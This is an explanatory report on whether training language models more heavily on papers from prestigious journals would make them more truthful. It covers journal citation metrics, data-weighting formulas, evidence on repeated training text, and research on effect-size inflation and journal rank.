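# Does weighting pretraining data by publication prestige make language models more truthful?

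## The proposal and the ideas it depends on

Prestige weighting is a proposal to train large language models more heavily on papers from prestigious journals. These models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge from a very large collection of documents that includes scientific papers. A developer would score each paper by the standing of the journal that published it, then train the model on high-scoring papers more often and low-scoring papers less often or never. The hope is that the model will make fewer false statements, especially about science and medicine.

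Laï-king and Paroubek (2024), in *Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics*, note that the developers of Galactica, a 2022 science model, had already excluded papers from journals with a low impact factor. Laï-king and Paroubek also selected medical abstracts by journal score themselves, and did no better than with abstracts picked at random.

For the proposal to work, three claims must all be true:

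1. Journal prestige tracks reliability: findings in highly ranked journals are more likely to be correct.
2. Extra exposure to a paper changes what the model asserts.
3. The change is large enough to measure.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A developer could confirm that repetition shapes a model's answers and still make the model less truthful by repeating false findings.

### How developers choose and weight text

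Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text slightly more probable, without checking whether the text is true.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the process in unusual detail because their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases its training data along with its models. They collected 9.3 trillion tokens and built a training mix of 5.9 trillion from them. Web pages supplied 76% of the mix and academic PDFs 13.6%.

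Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages with a quality filter, a rule or classifier that scores documents so that developers can discard those below a threshold. They trained their classifier to distinguish explanatory answers and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so a high "quality" score means only that a page resembles a good answer. A fluent, well-organised page could score well even if it is mistaken.

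They also used upweighting, which makes some documents count for more, usually by showing them to the model several times. In one example they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the top 5% seven times. When good text was scarce, this worked better than keeping one copy of every page above a single cut-off. Prestige weighting would do the same with papers, using a journal score instead of the classifier's score. Unlike a source label, which is text attached to a document to identify its origin, such as a journal name, upweighting by itself gives the model no information about why a paper is repeated.

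Whether anyone could detect a change depends partly on how much of the training data is academic. Doubling the weight of the top tenth of the academic text in a mix like Olmo 3's would add text equal to about 1.4% of the whole. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SciPedia*, give a reason to doubt that such small shifts show up in test scores. They took models that had seen no scientific text and trained them on another 600 billion tokens, half of them from raw scientific books and papers. The models did about as well as ones that had received only general text, even on questions written from the same kinds of books and papers. When Qin and colleagues cleaned the documents and had another model rewrite the papers with the reasoning spelled out, average scores rose by 2.12 points for the smaller model and 2.95 for the larger. Their tests covered broad knowledge and reasoning, though, and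 a test of particular disputed findings might detect a change that a broad average hides.

### How journal scores work

Journal prestige is a journal's standing among researchers. To weight training data by prestige, a developer has to express it as a number, and nearly all the available measures are based on citations.

The best known is the journal impact factor. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines it, for 2025, as follows:

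$$\text{impact factor} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

Suppose a journal published 200 articles and reviews in those two years. If publications from 2025 cite its output from that period 2,000 times, its impact factor is 2,000 ÷ 200 = 10. The numerator includes citations to editorials and letters, which the denominator doesn't count. If 300 of the 2,000 citations went to editorials and letters, the articles and reviews would average only 8.5. Since its 2025 release, Clarivate has left citations to and from retracted papers out of the numerator, but it still counts the papers in the denominator.

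An impact factor of 10 is weak evidence about any one article. Suppose that ten of the 200 articles drew 150 citations each, or 1,500 in total. The other 190 would share the remaining 500, fewer than three apiece. CWTS's *Methodology*, from a research centre at Leiden University that publishes journal statistics, describes this skew as typical and advises caution in judging single papers by their journal. *Deep impact*, a review of research on journal rank by Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013), reports that rank accounts for only 10 to 30% of the variation in papers' later citations, in data from 1902 to 2009. The link is this weak even though the impact factor is itself an average of citations. Citations also don't measure whether a paper is correct, because citing a paper to refute it raises the impact factor as much as citing it to build on it.

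SCImago Journal Rank, or SJR, gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. According to SCImago's *How SJR2 is calculated*, each of the N journals starts with the same prestige, 1/N. Each journal then passes prestige to the journals it cites, with more going to those it cites often and those close to it in subject. SCImago judges closeness by how often other papers cite the two journals together. A journal can pass on at most half of its prestige, and at most a tenth through any single citation, which makes it harder for groups of journals to inflate one another's scores. SCImago then divides each journal's total by the number of documents it published in the previous three years. A score of 2 means twice the average prestige per document. The method borrows from PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, as Elsevier explains in *What is SCImago Journal Rank (SJR)?*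 (2024).

Fields differ in how much they cite. A cell biologist may list eighty references where a mathematician lists fifteen, so comparing journals by average citations per paper favours biology. Source normalized impact per paper (SNIP) corrects for this by dividing a journal's average by the citation potential of its field, according to Elsevier's *What is Source Normalized Impact per Paper (SNIP)?* (2024). In a hypothetical example, a mathematics journal averaging 2 citations per paper in a field with a potential of 1 has a SNIP of 2, as does a biology journal averaging 8 in a field with a potential of 4. In practice, CWTS explains, a citation counts for less when the citing paper has a long reference list.

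The journal h-index is the largest number h such that h of the journal's articles have at least h citations each. If a journal's five articles have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 3 citations, its h-index is 4. Middlesex University points out in a library guide that one very highly cited paper cannot distort the index. But a journal's h-index can rise and never fall, and older articles have the advantage, according to The Company of Biologists' *Metrics definitions*. The index also isn't divided by the number of papers, so a large old journal can outscore a small selective one.

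None of these calculations includes a check on whether findings are correct. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) traces the impact factor to a tool that helped librarians decide which journals to buy, not to a measure of quality. People later redescribed it as a measure of "scientific impact" and on that basis used it to judge articles and researchers. Lee calls this kind of reasoning "inference by false ascent". Using the impact factor to set training weights would extend that reasoning to another purpose, which needs its own evidence.

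### What makes a finding reliable

The most direct test of a finding is whether it replicates, meaning that a study of the same question with new data gives the same result. Replication rates depend on what counts as the same result. Lee cites a large set of repeated psychology studies in which 36% succeeded when the new study had to find a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and 68% succeeded when the old and new data combined had to show a significant effect.

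Effect size is how large a measured difference or relationship is. A drug that lowers blood pressure by one point and a drug that lowers it by fifteen may both produce statistically significant results, but the second has a much larger effect size. Effect-size inflation is the amount by which published effects exceed the true ones because striking results are more likely to be published. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 80% power would miss a real effect of that size one time in five.

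A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper for error or misconduct. Retractions are rare, and many unretracted papers are wrong.

### Accuracy, truthfulness and calibration

To test whether prestige weighting worked, developers have to decide what to measure. Factual accuracy is the share of factual questions a model answers correctly. Truthfulness is avoiding false assertions, which a model can do either by answering correctly or by saying that it does not know. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its success rate. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

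A more accurate model can be less truthful, as results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) show. This benchmark, which the testing company revised in October 2026, reports accuracy and two measures that bear on truthfulness. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also over four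 times as many wrong ones.

Scoring by accuracy alone encourages guessing. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Under the net score, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper on the problem with accuracy scoring, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) presents one current method for measuring calibration on questions with free-text answers.

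Prestige weighting targets only some kinds of falsehood. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, an older benchmark, for the observation that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions, so wrong answers are not always random guesses. Better source material could plausibly reduce errors that a model learns from its training text, but it would do much less to stop the model from inventing answers to questions that the text never covered.

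If a benchmark's answer key comes from famous papers, a model that has learned an inflated finding from one of those papers will get credit for repeating it. A fair test needs answers based on later and better evidence.

### The best case for the proposal and the best case against it

Supporters can point out that prestigious journals receive far more papers than they can print, so they can turn away work with weak evidence. Some leading medical journals also employ statistical editors, who look for design and analysis errors that ordinary reviewers miss. Predatory journals, by contrast, take authors' money and do little or no real review. Lee warns that dishonest authors can now use language models to fabricate text, images and data quickly, and that predatory journals are ready to publish the results. A developer who gave these journals little or no weight would keep a lot of fabricated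 science away from the model.

This argument holds even though a journal's average is weak evidence about any one paper. Training involves millions of papers, and a score that is often wrong about individual papers can still improve the collection if it is right slightly more often than chance. Laï-king and Paroubek reasoned this way. They accepted that journal impact does not guarantee scientific quality, but thought filtering by it might still reduce noise in a large corpus.

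The case against prestige weighting is that prestigious journals select for novelty as well as rigour, and surprising results are more likely than expected ones to be flukes. Brembs and colleagues describe a common sequence in which a high-ranking journal publishes a striking finding, and lower-ranking journals later publish replication attempts that find a weaker effect or none. Prestige weighting would then train the model more heavily on the original claim than on the correction.

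Brembs and colleagues also checked whether higher-ranking journals publish studies with more statistical power, as one would expect if those journals were stricter about methods. Across 650 neuroscience studies, the correlation between power and impact factor was −0.01, effectively zero. Brembs and colleagues are not neutral, since they want to abolish journals, and their data cover one field and are more than a decade old. Still, the result counts against the assumption that more prestigious journals publish studies with better methods.

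Both cases could be right about different parts of the ranking. Journals with some standing may keep out most fabricated work, while the most famous ones may favour striking results that don't hold up. If so, a developer would benefit from giving less weight to the lowest-ranked publications, but giving more weight to the highest-ranked ones would either make no difference or do harm.

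## How journal scores become training weights

Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* that once developers have assembled a corpus, they normally give every document equal importance. To favour prestigious journals, a developer needs a rule that turns each journal's score into how many times its papers appear in training.

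### From paper to weight

The conversion takes five steps:

1. Match each paper to its journal, usually through the ISSN, an eight-digit code that identifies a periodical.
2. Look up the journal's score, ideally for the year in which the paper appeared.
3. Normalise the score by field and year, for example by dividing it by the field's average for that year.
4. Turn the normalised score into a weight.
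5. Sample the training text according to the weights.

One formula covers the last two steps. Suppose the training program draws short passages of equal length from a pool of scientific papers. The probability that a passage comes from document i is

$$p_i = \frac{\ell_i \, s_i^{\,g}}{\sum_j \ell_j \, s_j^{\,g}}$$

Here ℓ is a document's length in tokens, s is its normalised journal score, and the sum runs over every document in the pool. Length matters because a long paper contains more passages than a short one.

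The exponent g sets how strongly prestige counts. When g = 0, every score becomes 1, so sampling is uniform across passages. A journal with 16 times the score of another gets four times the weight per token when g = 0.5 and 16 times when g = 1. As g rises further, the highest-scoring journals take up nearly all of the sample.

*QuRating* (2024) uses a formula similar to this one to choose documents by model-assigned quality ratings. The probability of picking a document is proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its rating and τ is a constant called the temperature. If s is the logarithm of a journal score, exp(s/τ) is the score to the power 1/τ, so g = 1/τ. Because each document can be sampled only once, lowering τ towards zero turns the scheme into a hard cut-off that keeps only the top-rated documents.

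A hard cut-off gives a paper a weight of 1 if its journal scores above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A small error in the score of a journal near the threshold can therefore remove all of its papers, while with the formula the same error would only change their weights slightly. But a cut-off is less sensitive to extreme scores, since a journal that barely passes counts as much as the highest-scoring one.

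A developer can also apply weights without repeating any text. *ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the training error on each document by a weight between 0.1 and 5, based on the document's topic and the size of the model's recent errors on that topic. If journal scores replaced topics, a paper with a weight of 4 would affect the model about four times as much in a single pass as one with a weight of 1. This takes no extra training time, but evidence about repeated passes may not apply to it.

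### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1 trillion tokens, of which 50 billion are scientific text. Journals in the top tenth supply 5 billion of the scientific tokens. The developer gives text from those journals a weight of 4 and keeps the science budget at 50 billion tokens.

The top tier now counts as 5 × 4 = 20 billion tokens and the rest as 45 billion, for a total of 65 billion. Its share of the science budget is therefore 20 ÷ 65, or about 31%, which comes to 15.4 billion tokens. The top tier has only 5 billion distinct tokens, so the model trains on each of its papers about 3.1 times.

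| | Uniform sampling | Weight of 4 | Top tier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier tokens in training | 5 billion | 15.4 billion | 50 billion |
| Share of scientific tokens | 10% | 31% | 100% |
| Passes over each top-tier paper | 1 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Average passes over other papers | 1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Share of all training | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |

Because the budget is fixed, a weight of 4 produces only 3.1 passes. Four passes would require a weight of 6. Even after the top tier has tripled, 98.5% of training comes from other text.

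The extra passes for top-tier papers also leave fewer passes for other papers. If the program drew passages independently at random, it would miss about 46% of the lower-tier passages, even though they average 0.77 passes each. A more orderly method is to fix the number of copies in advance. The developer could include three copies of every top-tier paper, add a fourth copy of about 8% of them, and drop a random 23% of the lower-tier papers.

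### How much science open corpora contain

The example's 5% lies between the science shares of published training mixes. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA collection in which scientific text makes up 33 billion of about 2,000 billion tokens, or 1.6%. Science makes up 14.4% of Dolma 3, the mix for Olmo 3, in which Ettinger and colleagues included both the academic PDFs and papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without journal review. The same two sources make up 12.3% of *Bolmo Mix*, a smaller corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. With a science share like Dolma 3's, a weight of 4 would raise the top tenth from 1.4% of all training to 4.4%.

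Zhu and colleagues say it is common to give extra weight to academic text as a whole, but Ettinger and colleagues do not include journal rank among the criteria they describe for Dolma 3. They removed PDFs that were not in English or that consisted largely of tables or numbers, and sorted the rest by topic. To choose the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixes and estimated which mix would give the best test results. They used the arXiv papers about 2.4 times each on average, drawing 50.8 billion tokens from a pool of 21.4 billion, but they chose arXiv mainly because its files preserve mathematical notation.

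Galactica's impact-factor filter is the clearest precedent for using journal rank. Laï-king and Paroubek found in 2024 that the developers of most other models trained on PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers, did not describe how they selected individual papers.

Parmar and colleagues tested weights based on reputation, but for whole sources rather than journals. They set one group of weights by hand according to how good each source seemed, and another by spreading the weight as evenly as possible across sources without repeating any. Training with the even weights gave an average score of 67.14 on standard tests, compared with 65.85 for the hand-set weights. This is a single comparison between broad categories such as news and books, but it's a reason not to assume that intuitions about quality make good weights.

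### How often a paper can usefully repeat

Repeating a paper in the training data helps a model less than adding an equally good new one. Research on the size of this difference has mostly measured prediction error on unseen text or scores on broad tests, so it provides little evidence about which claims a model learns.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and repeated the whole corpus up to 1,500 times. One model had 8.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. After four passes over 44 billion tokens, its prediction error was only 0.5% higher than after one pass over 178 billion. Returns fell steeply after about 16 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues summarised the pattern with a formula for effective data, D′, the amount of fresh text that would have the same benefit:

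$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. In the worked example, U is 5 billion and R is about 2.1, so the 15.4 billion tokens of top-tier training are worth about 14.7 billion fresh ones (D′). If the developer used only the top tier, R would be 9, and 50 billion tokens of training would be worth about 39 billion fresh ones. No amount of repetition could make those 5 billion tokens worth more than 80 billion fresh ones. These figures are rough, because the formula comes from experiments that repeated the whole corpus rather than a small part of it.

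In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to pick out the best tenth of a web corpus and found that ten passes over that tenth beat one pass over the whole corpus. They had to strengthen weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and makes repetition less harmful. In a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling weight decay raised the ten-pass score from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over ten times as much text of the same quality scored 0.550.

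Fang and colleagues then varied the number of copies of individual documents, with a training budget of 138 billion tokens. With 3.8 trillion tokens to choose from, training on one copy of each of the best documents scored 46.1. Using up to four copies, with more for better documents, scored 46.0, so repetition didn't help. With only 280 billion tokens to choose from, a graded scheme of up to five copies did best, scoring 41.2 against 40.4 for two kinds of cut-off. This small advantage favours the formula over a hard threshold when good text is scarce, but it depends on a score that identifies useful documents, which a journal score might not do.

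More recent measurements suggest that repeated text loses value sooner. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300.

Chai and Xiong also repeated only part of the text, which is closer to prestige weighting. When half of the training came from text repeated twice, prediction error rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte. When that text appeared eight times, the increase was roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The increase grew faster than the repeated share, so it should be very small when that share is 1.5%. The order of the copies mattered much more. Showing the model the same block of text several times in a row raised the error by up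 to 0.46 bits per byte, so a developer should spread the copies of a paper across the whole run.

Repeating a small pool of documents many times can harm a model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of training to repeated documents and varied the number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, about 155 repeats did the most harm, wasting a third of the computing power. The most harmful number of repeats was lower for larger models. Extending the trend to 10 billion parameters would put it near six, close to the example's 3.1. But 344 million parameters was the largest size they tested, and they caution against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models. The repeated share in the example is also much smaller than 10%.

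Repetition can also mislead a developer who chooses g by running small trials. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed 120 million tokens of PubMed abstracts with web text and looked for the share of abstracts that best trained a model to predict unseen ones. For their largest model, a trial with one-sixteenth of the full training budget missed the best share by 70 percentage points, because a short run repeats the abstracts far fewer times. When they shrank the pool of abstracts by the same factor as the run, the error fell to 15 points. A one-sixteenth trial of the worked example should therefore use only about 0.3 billion of the 5 billion top-tier tokens.

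### Where the procedure breaks

The first step is to match each paper to a journal, and many papers can't be matched. Even in PubMed, which provides a structured record for each paper, some abstracts had no ISSN, and Laï-king and Paroubek discarded them. A PDF from a web crawl may have no record. The developer would have to extract its title and search for it in a bibliographic database, then choose a default weight for papers without a match. A default of zero would favour papers with good records, whatever the standing of their journals.

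Raising scores to a power excludes every text that scores zero, because zero to any positive power is still zero. In Laï-king and Paroubek's data, more than a quarter of the abstracts came from journals with an SJR of 0. A developer who set g to 0.01, expecting almost uniform sampling, would lose all of those abstracts. Adding a small constant to every score avoids this. So does using the raw score as s in *QuRating*'s formula, since exp(0) = 1. Tied scores also cause problems for cut-offs. Laï-king and Paroubek could not isolate the bottom quarter of their abstracts because more than a quarter shared the same score.

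Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, have no journal score. A developer could give a preprint the score of the journal that later published the paper, but the preprint may contain errors that reviewers went on to correct. A developer might also remove near-copies of documents, as Ettinger and colleagues did for PDFs with a method that targets pairs at least 75% similar. This could delete the journal version of a paper and keep the preprint, so the developer would need to match papers to journals first.

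Paywalls can cancel out the weighting. Ettinger and colleagues' crawler does not bypass them, and for many subscription journals the only free text is the abstract. Suppose a prestigious paper is available only as a 300-token abstract, while a paper from an ordinary journal is available in full at 10,000 tokens. With a weight of 4, the abstract counts as 1,200 tokens, so the ordinary paper still gets over eight times as much training. Equal training would require a weight of about 33, and the model would see the same abstract 33 times for each pass over the full paper. The model would also learn the prestigious paper's conclusions without most of its methods and limitations.

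Raw impact factors favour biology, so a model trained on the top-ranked journals might do better on medical questions because its training data contained more biology, rather than because the journals were prestigious. Ranking journals within each field removes much of this bias, but general journals such as *Nature* don't belong to one field, so the developer would have to classify their papers individually. The topic labels in Dolma 3 are too coarse for this, since one of its 24 topics is "Science, Math, and Technology". A ranking of journals would also miss conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work.

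## How selecting striking results inflates effect sizes

Prestigious journals' preference for novel results can be weak. Brembs and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which journal rank accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how novel a trial's main result was. But even a weak preference could make a journal less reliable, because surprising claims are less likely to be true to begin with and striking estimates tend to overstate the true effect. Both problems would arise even if every researcher were honest and competent.

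### Surprising claims start out less probable

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates what share of statistically significant findings are true. In the simplest version of the calculation, the share depends on statistical power, the significance level, and the prior odds. The significance level, α, is the probability that a study of a nonexistent effect gives a significant result, and researchers usually set it at 0.05. The prior odds, R, are the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test.

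Suppose researchers test F false hypotheses and R × F true ones. The true hypotheses yield power × R × F significant results, and the false ones yield α × F. Dividing the true findings by all the findings, F cancels out:

$$\text{share of findings that are true} = \frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \alpha}$$

Suppose half of 100 hypotheses are true, and each is tested with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The 50 true hypotheses yield 40 significant results and the 50 false ones yield 2.5, so 94% of the significant results (40 ÷ 42.5) are true. Fraley and Vazire (2014), in *The N-Pact Factor*, work through the same case and show that with 20% power the share falls to 80%.

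Now suppose the hypotheses are surprising, so that only 10 of the 100 are true, and the studies have 35% power. On average, the true hypotheses yield 3.5 significant results and the false ones 4.5, so only 44% of the significant findings are true.

Larger samples would solve only part of this problem. With prior odds of 1 to 9, raising power to 80% brings the share of true findings to 64%, and even perfect power would bring it only to 69%. An editor who likes surprising claims would also have to demand stronger evidence for them. At 80% power, a significance level of 0.005 would raise the share to 95%.

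These figures assume that researchers report exactly what their planned analysis showed. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the proportion of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive, for example by trying several analyses and publishing the one that worked. With a bias of 10%, the figure for the first case falls from 94% to 85%, and the figure for the second falls from 44% to 24%. Bias also removes most of the benefit of a stricter threshold, cutting the 95% to 47%, because most of the false findings now come from bias rather than chance. Prestigious journals could reduce this bias if their statistical editors catch selective analysis, which might make up for a preference for surprising claims.

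Competition between teams lowers the share of true findings further. If five teams test each hypothesis in the second case, and journals publish a finding as soon as any team gets a significant result, the share drops from 44% to 30%, even without bias. Ioannidis therefore expects isolated findings to be less reliable in popular fields, where teams race to publish their most impressive positive results.

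Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called his proof partly circular because the model severely limits how much evidence any study can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any significance level, and that most findings from small or non-randomised studies would probably be false even without bias. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) describes another simplification in the model, which treats every hypothesis as either true or false even though many effects are real but smaller than reported.

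The formula shows that if two journals publish equally well-conducted studies, the one that prefers surprising claims will publish more false ones. We can't use it to calculate what share of *Nature*'s findings are false, because nobody knows the prior odds for any particular journal's papers.

### Significant results from small studies overstate effects

Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, and researchers compare 50 treated people with 50 untreated ones. The two groups will differ somewhat by chance even before treatment, so the estimate varies from study to study. Its standard error, which measures this variation, is √(2/50) = 0.2. To be significant at the 0.05 level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.39 standard deviations. A study of this size can therefore find a significant benefit only if its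 estimate is at least 1.96 times the true effect.

If δ is the true effect and s is the standard error, the average significant estimate in the right direction is

$$\delta + s\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}, \qquad c = 1.96 - \frac{\delta}{s}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at c and Φ is the area to the left of c. With 50 people per group, the result is about 0.50, two and a half times the true effect.

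| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.22 |

The inflation comes entirely from selection. If journals published every result, the estimates would average 0.2 whatever the sample size.

An editor who looks for large effects adds a second round of selection. If a journal accepted only estimates of 0.6 or more, the accepted studies with 50 people per group would report an average effect of 0.67. Studies with 400 people per group would almost never be accepted, because their estimates are rarely that far from 0.2. The editor would end up publishing small studies even without preferring them.

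Power as low as 17% is common. *Low statistical power in biomedical science* (Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues, 2017) estimated that about half of the studies linking biological, environmental or cognitive factors to disease had 20% power or less. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017) examined 26,841 test results from psychology and neuroscience papers. The median effect was 0.93 standard deviations among significant results and 0.24 among nonsignificant results. Some of that gap reflects real differences between the effects, but the studies were also so small that only large estimates could reach significance.

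### Whether inflation grows with journal rank

The clearest evidence that selecting striking results inflates effect sizes comes from psychiatric genetics. In *Bias in genetic association studies and impact factor* (2009), Munafò, Stothart and Flint examined 81 studies that each tested whether a particular gene was linked to a psychiatric trait. They divided each study's effect by the estimate from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of studies on the same question. A ratio of 2 means a study reported twice the likely true effect. According to a later review by Brembs, *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (2018), studies in journals with higher impact factors had higher ratios and smaller samples.

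However, this field is an extreme case. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) found in *Power-up* that power varies widely across neuroscience and is particularly low in studies of this kind. Because of this low power, a journal's preference for striking results would inflate effect sizes more here than in a field with large studies.

In a later and much broader test, *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* (2016), Dumas-Mallet, Button, Munafò and colleagues took 663 reported links between a disease and a marker or risk factor, and compared the first study of each with a meta-analysis. They tested whether inflation was related to impact factor in three medical areas and eight subgroups. Only three subgroups showed a relationship, with impact factor accounting for 6%, 6% and 11% of the variation in inflation. None of the three results would survive a standard correction for running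 11 tests. When the researchers compared rankings instead of raw values, which reduces the influence of a few extreme journals or studies, they found no significant relationship in any area or subgroup.

Dumas-Mallet and colleagues used each journal's 2012 impact factor even for papers published decades earlier, which could have hidden part of a real relationship. But they found no group in which inflation fell as impact factor rose, the pattern supporters of prestige weighting would need. The type of study mattered far more than the journal. Among significant first reports in psychiatry, 38 of 45 on behaviour or cognition held up, compared with 3 of 46 on genes. First reports with very strong statistical evidence (p < 0.005) held up no better than the others, as one would expect if bias rather than chance produced many of the errors.

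#### Sample size and power

Other researchers have compared journals by the size or power of their studies, which is easier than measuring inflation directly. Fraley and Vazire recorded the sample sizes of 1,934 studies published in six psychology journals from 2006 to 2010. The typical sample ranged from 73 people in *Psychological Science* to 178 in the *Journal of Personality*. Samples of those sizes give 40% and 77% power, respectively, to detect an effect of average size in the field. Journals with higher impact factors tended to publish smaller studies, with a correlation of −0.48. That correlation is not statistically significant, because with only six journals it would have to be stronger than 0.81 in either direction.

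The pattern did not last. *Journal N-Pact Factors From 2011 to 2019* (2022), which covers nine journals, reports that sample size was "largely independent" of measures of impact. Samples had also grown, and by 2019 studies in eight of the nine journals had at least 80% power, on average, to detect an effect of roughly average size for the field. A developer who used the older correlation to penalise prestigious psychology journals would mark down many recent papers for a weakness they do not have.

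*Long-term trends (1980–2017) in the N-pact factor* (Kossmeier, Vilsmeier and colleagues, 2019) found positive correlations, from 0.63 to 0.80, between sample size and impact factor within two journals followed over time. Both rose over the years, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate, so these correlations are little evidence of whether prestigious journals publish larger studies than ordinary ones.

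Szucs and Ioannidis compared 18 journals and found that those with higher impact factors had lower median power, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.46 depending on the effect size to be detected. They attribute this to cognitive neuroscience journals, which had the highest impact factors and the smallest samples. Brain scans are expensive, so studies use fewer participants. If they are right, the correlation mainly reflects a difference between fields, and a developer could remove much of it by ranking journals within each field. A later correction (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2021) slightly raised the power estimates, to a median of 46% for medium-sized effects, but did not change the overall conclusions.

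Comparing studies that use the same method avoids most of this problem. In *Effect size and statistical power in the rodent fear conditioning literature*, Carneiro, Moulin and colleagues (2018) reviewed 122 articles from 2013 in which researchers trained rats or mice to associate a place or sound with a shock and then measured how long the animals froze. Impact factor had a correlation of −0.05 with effect size and 0.05 with statistical power. With about 100 articles, these results rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Carneiro and colleagues also had no independent estimate of each true effect, so they could test whether prestigious journals published larger effects but not whether those effects were more exaggerated. Brembs and colleagues also found a near-zero correlation between power and journal rank across 650 neuroscience studies.

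#### Clinical trials

Clinical trials matter more than rodent experiments for a model that people ask about their health, and the evidence from trials is more favourable to prestigious journals. *Journal impact factor, trial effect size, and methodological quality appear scantly related* (Saginur, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) analysed 189 randomised trials that recorded deaths. Across all the trials, the odds of reporting a significant difference in death rates rose by 9% for each additional point of the journal's impact factor.

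That comparison mixes trials of very different treatments, so Saginur and colleagues also compared trials that addressed the same question. The odds of appearing in a high-impact journal were 1.4 times as high for trials in which the treatment at least halved the death rate as for trials that found a smaller benefit. The 95% confidence interval, 0.42 to 4.4, is compatible with a large difference in either direction. Adjusting for trial quality and other factors raised the estimate to 2.5, with an interval from 0.6 to 10. The researchers call the evidence "very uncertain", and their title is better read as a failure to find a relationship than as proof that none exists. Trials in high-impact journals did tend to be larger, which should reduce inflation, whereas the older psychology data showed the opposite pattern in study size.

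*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) examined treatment studies with more than 2,000 citations, all from journals with impact factors above 14. It found essentially no inflation in the 24 studies that had a suitable follow-up, where the original effects were on average 1.03 times as large as the later ones (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.21). An earlier study of highly cited clinical research from 1990 to 2003 had found that later work contradicted 16% of the original results and reported weaker effects for another 16%. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that compulsory trial registration and stricter reporting rules may have helped.

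Of the 89 highly cited studies, 65 had no suitable follow-up, and 80 came from a single journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The analysis also had no comparison group of trials from ordinary journals, so this good result doesn't show that prestige made the difference. Large, registered trials in ordinary journals might be just as accurate.

#### Quality of methods

Prestigious journals could also reduce inflation by requiring better methods. *Quantity and quality are increasing but there's room for improvement* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.21 between impact factor and a standard quality score across 1,655 articles on randomised trials of exercise and other physical activity. This does favour prestige, but only slightly, since it leaves most of the variation in quality unexplained.

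Animal research points the other way. Brembs's 2018 review describes an analysis of 2,671 publications that tested treatments in animal models of disease. Papers in higher-ranking journals were less likely to report random assignment of animals to groups, a basic protection against bias. They were as likely as other papers to report that whoever assessed the animals didn't know which treatment each had received. The missing reports may be partly due to limited space, because some prestigious journals print very short methods sections, but a reader can't tell whether an unreported safeguard was used.

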